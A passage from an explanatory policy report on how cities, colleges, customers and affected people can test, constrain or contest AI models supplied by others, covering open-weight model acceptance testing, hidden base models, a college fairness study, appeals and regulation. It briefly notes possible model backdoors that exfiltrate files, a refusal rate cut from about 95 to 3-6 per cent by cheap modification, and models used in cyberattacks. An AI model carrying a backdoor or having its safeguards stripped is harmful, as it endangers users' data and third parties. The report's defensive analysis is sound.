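The city needs to run an acceptance test on the exact compressed and adapted version of the model it will use, with enough trials for the level of risk. It should also test whether changing an irrelevant detail affects the output. Staff could submit the same 500 case files twice, changing only the claimant's nationality the second time, and compare the summaries. A company that wants a model to write code could submit the same requests with and without a mention of a politically sensitive subject, then count the security flaws in each set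 of results. The download usually doesn't include the filters the developer uses on its own hosted service, so the city must add any it needs.

**The city should limit what the model can reach.** The model can open a network connection only through the software that runs it, so the city should block that software's outgoing connections and let it read only the file it is summarising. This would stop a backdoor from sending the file out. It wouldn't prevent a bad summary, so a benefits officer still has to check the original before making a decision. The city should also restrict who can change the model's weights. Bot Mutiny reports that the refusal rate of one recent Chinese model fell from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent after modifications that cost an estimated $4,400.

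**The city should decide who will maintain the model.** Nobody will notify the city when a researcher finds a fault in it. Somebody has to watch for such news, repeat the tests after each change, update the surrounding software and plan a replacement. If this work takes a fifth of an engineer's time, and the engineer costs $200,000 a year (an invented figure), the free model costs the city $40,000 a year, not counting computing.

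A small city might do better to pay an integrator or a host to run the model, because either can promise by contract to check the hash, give notice of changes and move the city to a new model when necessary. Neither can promise anything about how the developer trained the weights. The city also shouldn't assume that the developer will keep releasing better versions. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government has not settled how to balance openness with control.

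### When the model is inside something else

Anysphere, the third company in the House investigation, makes the coding tool Cursor. It built Composer 2, Cursor's main model, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the committees, this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Cursor's customers had a contract with Anysphere, but many of them could not have known that they were also relying on Moonshot.

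A customer in this position has no influence over Moonshot but may have some over Anysphere. It could require Anysphere to name every model that the product's own model was built from, back to the original, and to give notice before changing any of them. Asking only for the name of the current model could miss the base model, because a supplier that has fine-tuned one can truthfully call the result its own. The contract should let the customer leave without a penalty if the supplier conceals a base model. The chairs recommend a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials for the same purpose, though a supplier could still leave a model off the list.

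Knowing the base model's name lets a customer look up the model's known faults and decide whether to use the product, but not change the model. A customer that objects to how the supplier's system treats people may be able to adjust only the system's output.

### A college that could adjust only the answers

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how much such adjustments can achieve. They worked with a public college in Ontario that uses an early warning system to predict which students are unlikely to finish their programme, so that advisers can contact them. The college had bought a platform that builds the predictive models automatically. College staff could see little of how the platform processed the data and could not change the algorithm it chose.

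The researchers could not experiment on the live system, so they trained a replica of the same general type on the college's records of 168,550 students entering their first semester. They then treated the replica as if a supplier controlled it. They could use its scores, the students' demographic groups and their past results, but could not look inside the model or retrain it. They applied six published methods for making predictions fairer, one of which also used the college's data to build a rough stand-in for the model. They measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had not used for training or tuning.

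The system can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag a student who would have finished anyway, which wastes an adviser's time and may stigmatise the student. Or it can miss a student who is going to drop out or fail, in which case the adviser never learns that the student needs help. The table shows the results when the researchers tried to reduce the gap between domestic and international students:

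| Correction | Domestic students flagged | International students flagged | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% |
| One new cut-off score for everyone | 21% | 8% | 50% | 56% |
| Separate adjustment for each group | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% |
| Relabel borderline students by group | 29% | 8% | 38% | 58% |
| Reverse predictions with a high "bias score" | 24% | 9% | 44% | 55% |
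| Correct predictions that seem to depend on group | 24% | 4% | 44% | 77% |
| Force equal flag rates | 53% | 56% | 16% | 9% |

Most of the methods changed little, but the one that looked for predictions depending on a student's group did harm. It treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one and moved 706 international students off the list, although the system already flagged international students less often. The published rates imply that about 580 of them did not go on to succeed. When McConvey and colleagues set the method to treat domestic students as the disadvantaged group instead, it changed nothing.

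Forcing equal flag rates caught far more struggling students, but only by flagging more than half of all students. In the researchers' example of a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term, too many for the list to help them decide whom to call first.

One correction almost eliminated the difference between men and women in how often the system correctly recognised students who would succeed, reducing it from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3. It did this by predicting success for nearly everyone, so the share of struggling women whom the system missed rose from 56 to 84 per cent, and the share of struggling men from 41 to 73 per cent. A manager who tracked only the difference between men and women would see a success. McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" for corrections that improve the measured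 score while the mistakes that affect students stay the same or get worse.

The college had also put non-binary students and those with no recorded gender into a single category, with only 42 people in the test data. Three methods appeared to increase the share of successful students in this group that the system correctly identified from 67 to 72 per cent. The reported rates imply that only 18 of the 42 succeeded, so each method improved the result by one student.

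Some of these failures are mathematical and would occur with any supplier. If 10 of 100 students in one group and 30 of 100 in another are going to drop out, a perfect system flags 10 and 30. Making the rates at which the groups are flagged equal means flagging some students who need no help or missing some who do. Adjusting the model's answers lets the user choose between these mistakes, but it can't add information that the model lacks. It also did not let the college change which facts about students the model relied on, how the platform processed those facts or what the platform optimised.

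The study gives good evidence that correcting a model's outputs is a poor substitute for influencing its design, but it doesn't show that influencing the design would have solved the problem, because McConvey and colleagues did not redesign the model and compare the results. The college had chosen the gender categories and a definition of "success" that counted a transfer to another institution as a failure. It could change both without asking the supplier, though it might then need the supplier to retrain the model. The replica may make different mistakes from the live system, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied elsewhere.

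McConvey and colleagues want contracts to require information about training data, regular audits shared with student representatives, and a right to have the model retrained when circumstances change. They also suggest student boards with authority over which kind of fairness the college pursues. Their suggestion to hire more advisers needs no cooperation from the supplier, and they cite research finding that this can help students more than improving the predictions.

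### What people subject to a system can do

A person can refuse to use a system or contest its result. EU data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by a machine. An early warning system that flags students to an adviser would probably fall outside that right, because the adviser decides what to do about each flag. People also can't contest a result they don't know about. A student who is wrongly flagged may hear from an adviser and can object, but a student the system misses receives no decision to appeal. Individual appeals are therefore likely to correct needless flags but not to help missed students. Finding those students requires records of the system's errors across all students, which a single student can't obtain.

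Consultation before the purchase can deal with problems that no appeal would reveal. Students, for example, could have asked why a transfer counted as failure. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes that cities give residents rights to notice, documentation, participation and a way to contest the AI used in public spaces, and write matching duties into purchasing rules. In Mushkani's own work in Montréal, researchers adjusted an image-generating model to the preferences of community groups, and residents then compared its pictures with those of the original. They preferred the adjusted model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, but had no preference in 1,100. This suggests that participation can have some effect on a model without producing an answer that everyone shares. Consultation needs to happen while the buyer can still say no, and the buyer should publish its reasons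 if it goes ahead against strong objections.

Employees are often better placed than students or residents because they can act together. A union can bargain for notice of new systems, access to the systems' error records, and a rule that no one loses a job because of a score alone. In Germany, an employer must reach agreement with the works council, an elected body of employees, before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This requirement gives workers influence before the employer signs with the supplier, but it is of little use to job applicants or in workplaces without a works council.

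People who have no contract with a developer can sometimes change a customer's purchase, as Houston's teachers did. In the early 2010s the city's school district judged teachers partly on scores from EVAAS, a program sold by the software company SAS that estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test results. SAS kept the method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. The teachers' union sued in 2014, and in 2016 the school board let the contract with SAS lapse. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected some of the teachers' claims but let them pursue the claim that dismissing them based on scores they couldn't check would deny them due process. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not independently verify.

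The settlement clearly changed what the district could do with any replacement. The lawsuit may also have ended the contract, but the timing doesn't prove it, since scores of this kind were already controversial. Unlike many people, the teachers had a union to pay for the case and worked for a public body, which the US Constitution requires to follow a fair procedure before taking away certain jobs. A warehouse worker in a private company could not have made the same claim.

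People without a union can complain to an ombudsman, a data-protection authority or an equality body. A complaint costs little and may prompt an investigation of everyone's records, but the process can be slow, and some of these bodies can only make recommendations.

Liability law is the main way for an injured person to seek compensation from a developer they have no contract with. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows claims against the maker of a defective component, which could include a model inside another company's product. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it would not compensate a resident who lost benefits or a student who never heard from an adviser. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial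 activity, and a developer that gives its weights away may argue that it is exempt.

### Where only regulation of the developer would help

A single college can't make the supplier of an early warning system report how often the system misses struggling students in each group. A law could require every supplier to report this before selling such a system, and to let buyers test it. This would also benefit students at colleges that had never thought to ask for the information or a test.

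The need for regulation is clearest when somebody else's use of a model causes the harm. The House chairs report that Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, has released an open-weight model that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. An American developer judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. The chairs also cite public reports that the attacker in a series of breaches at South Korean banks used a tool running on a DeepSeek model. The banks' customers had no contract with DeepSeek, and the attacker had no reason to follow anybody's procurement rules. An American company that refuses to use these models may protect its own systems from hidden flaws, but attackers can still download the models.

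Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so a rule against dangerous releases has to bind the relevant developers before they publish. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A US law that restricted only American developers might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months rather than years. Restricting Chinese releases would require action by China's government, perhaps as part of an international agreement. Webster notes that in a July speech Xi Jinping called both for open-source development and for AI to remain secure and controllable.
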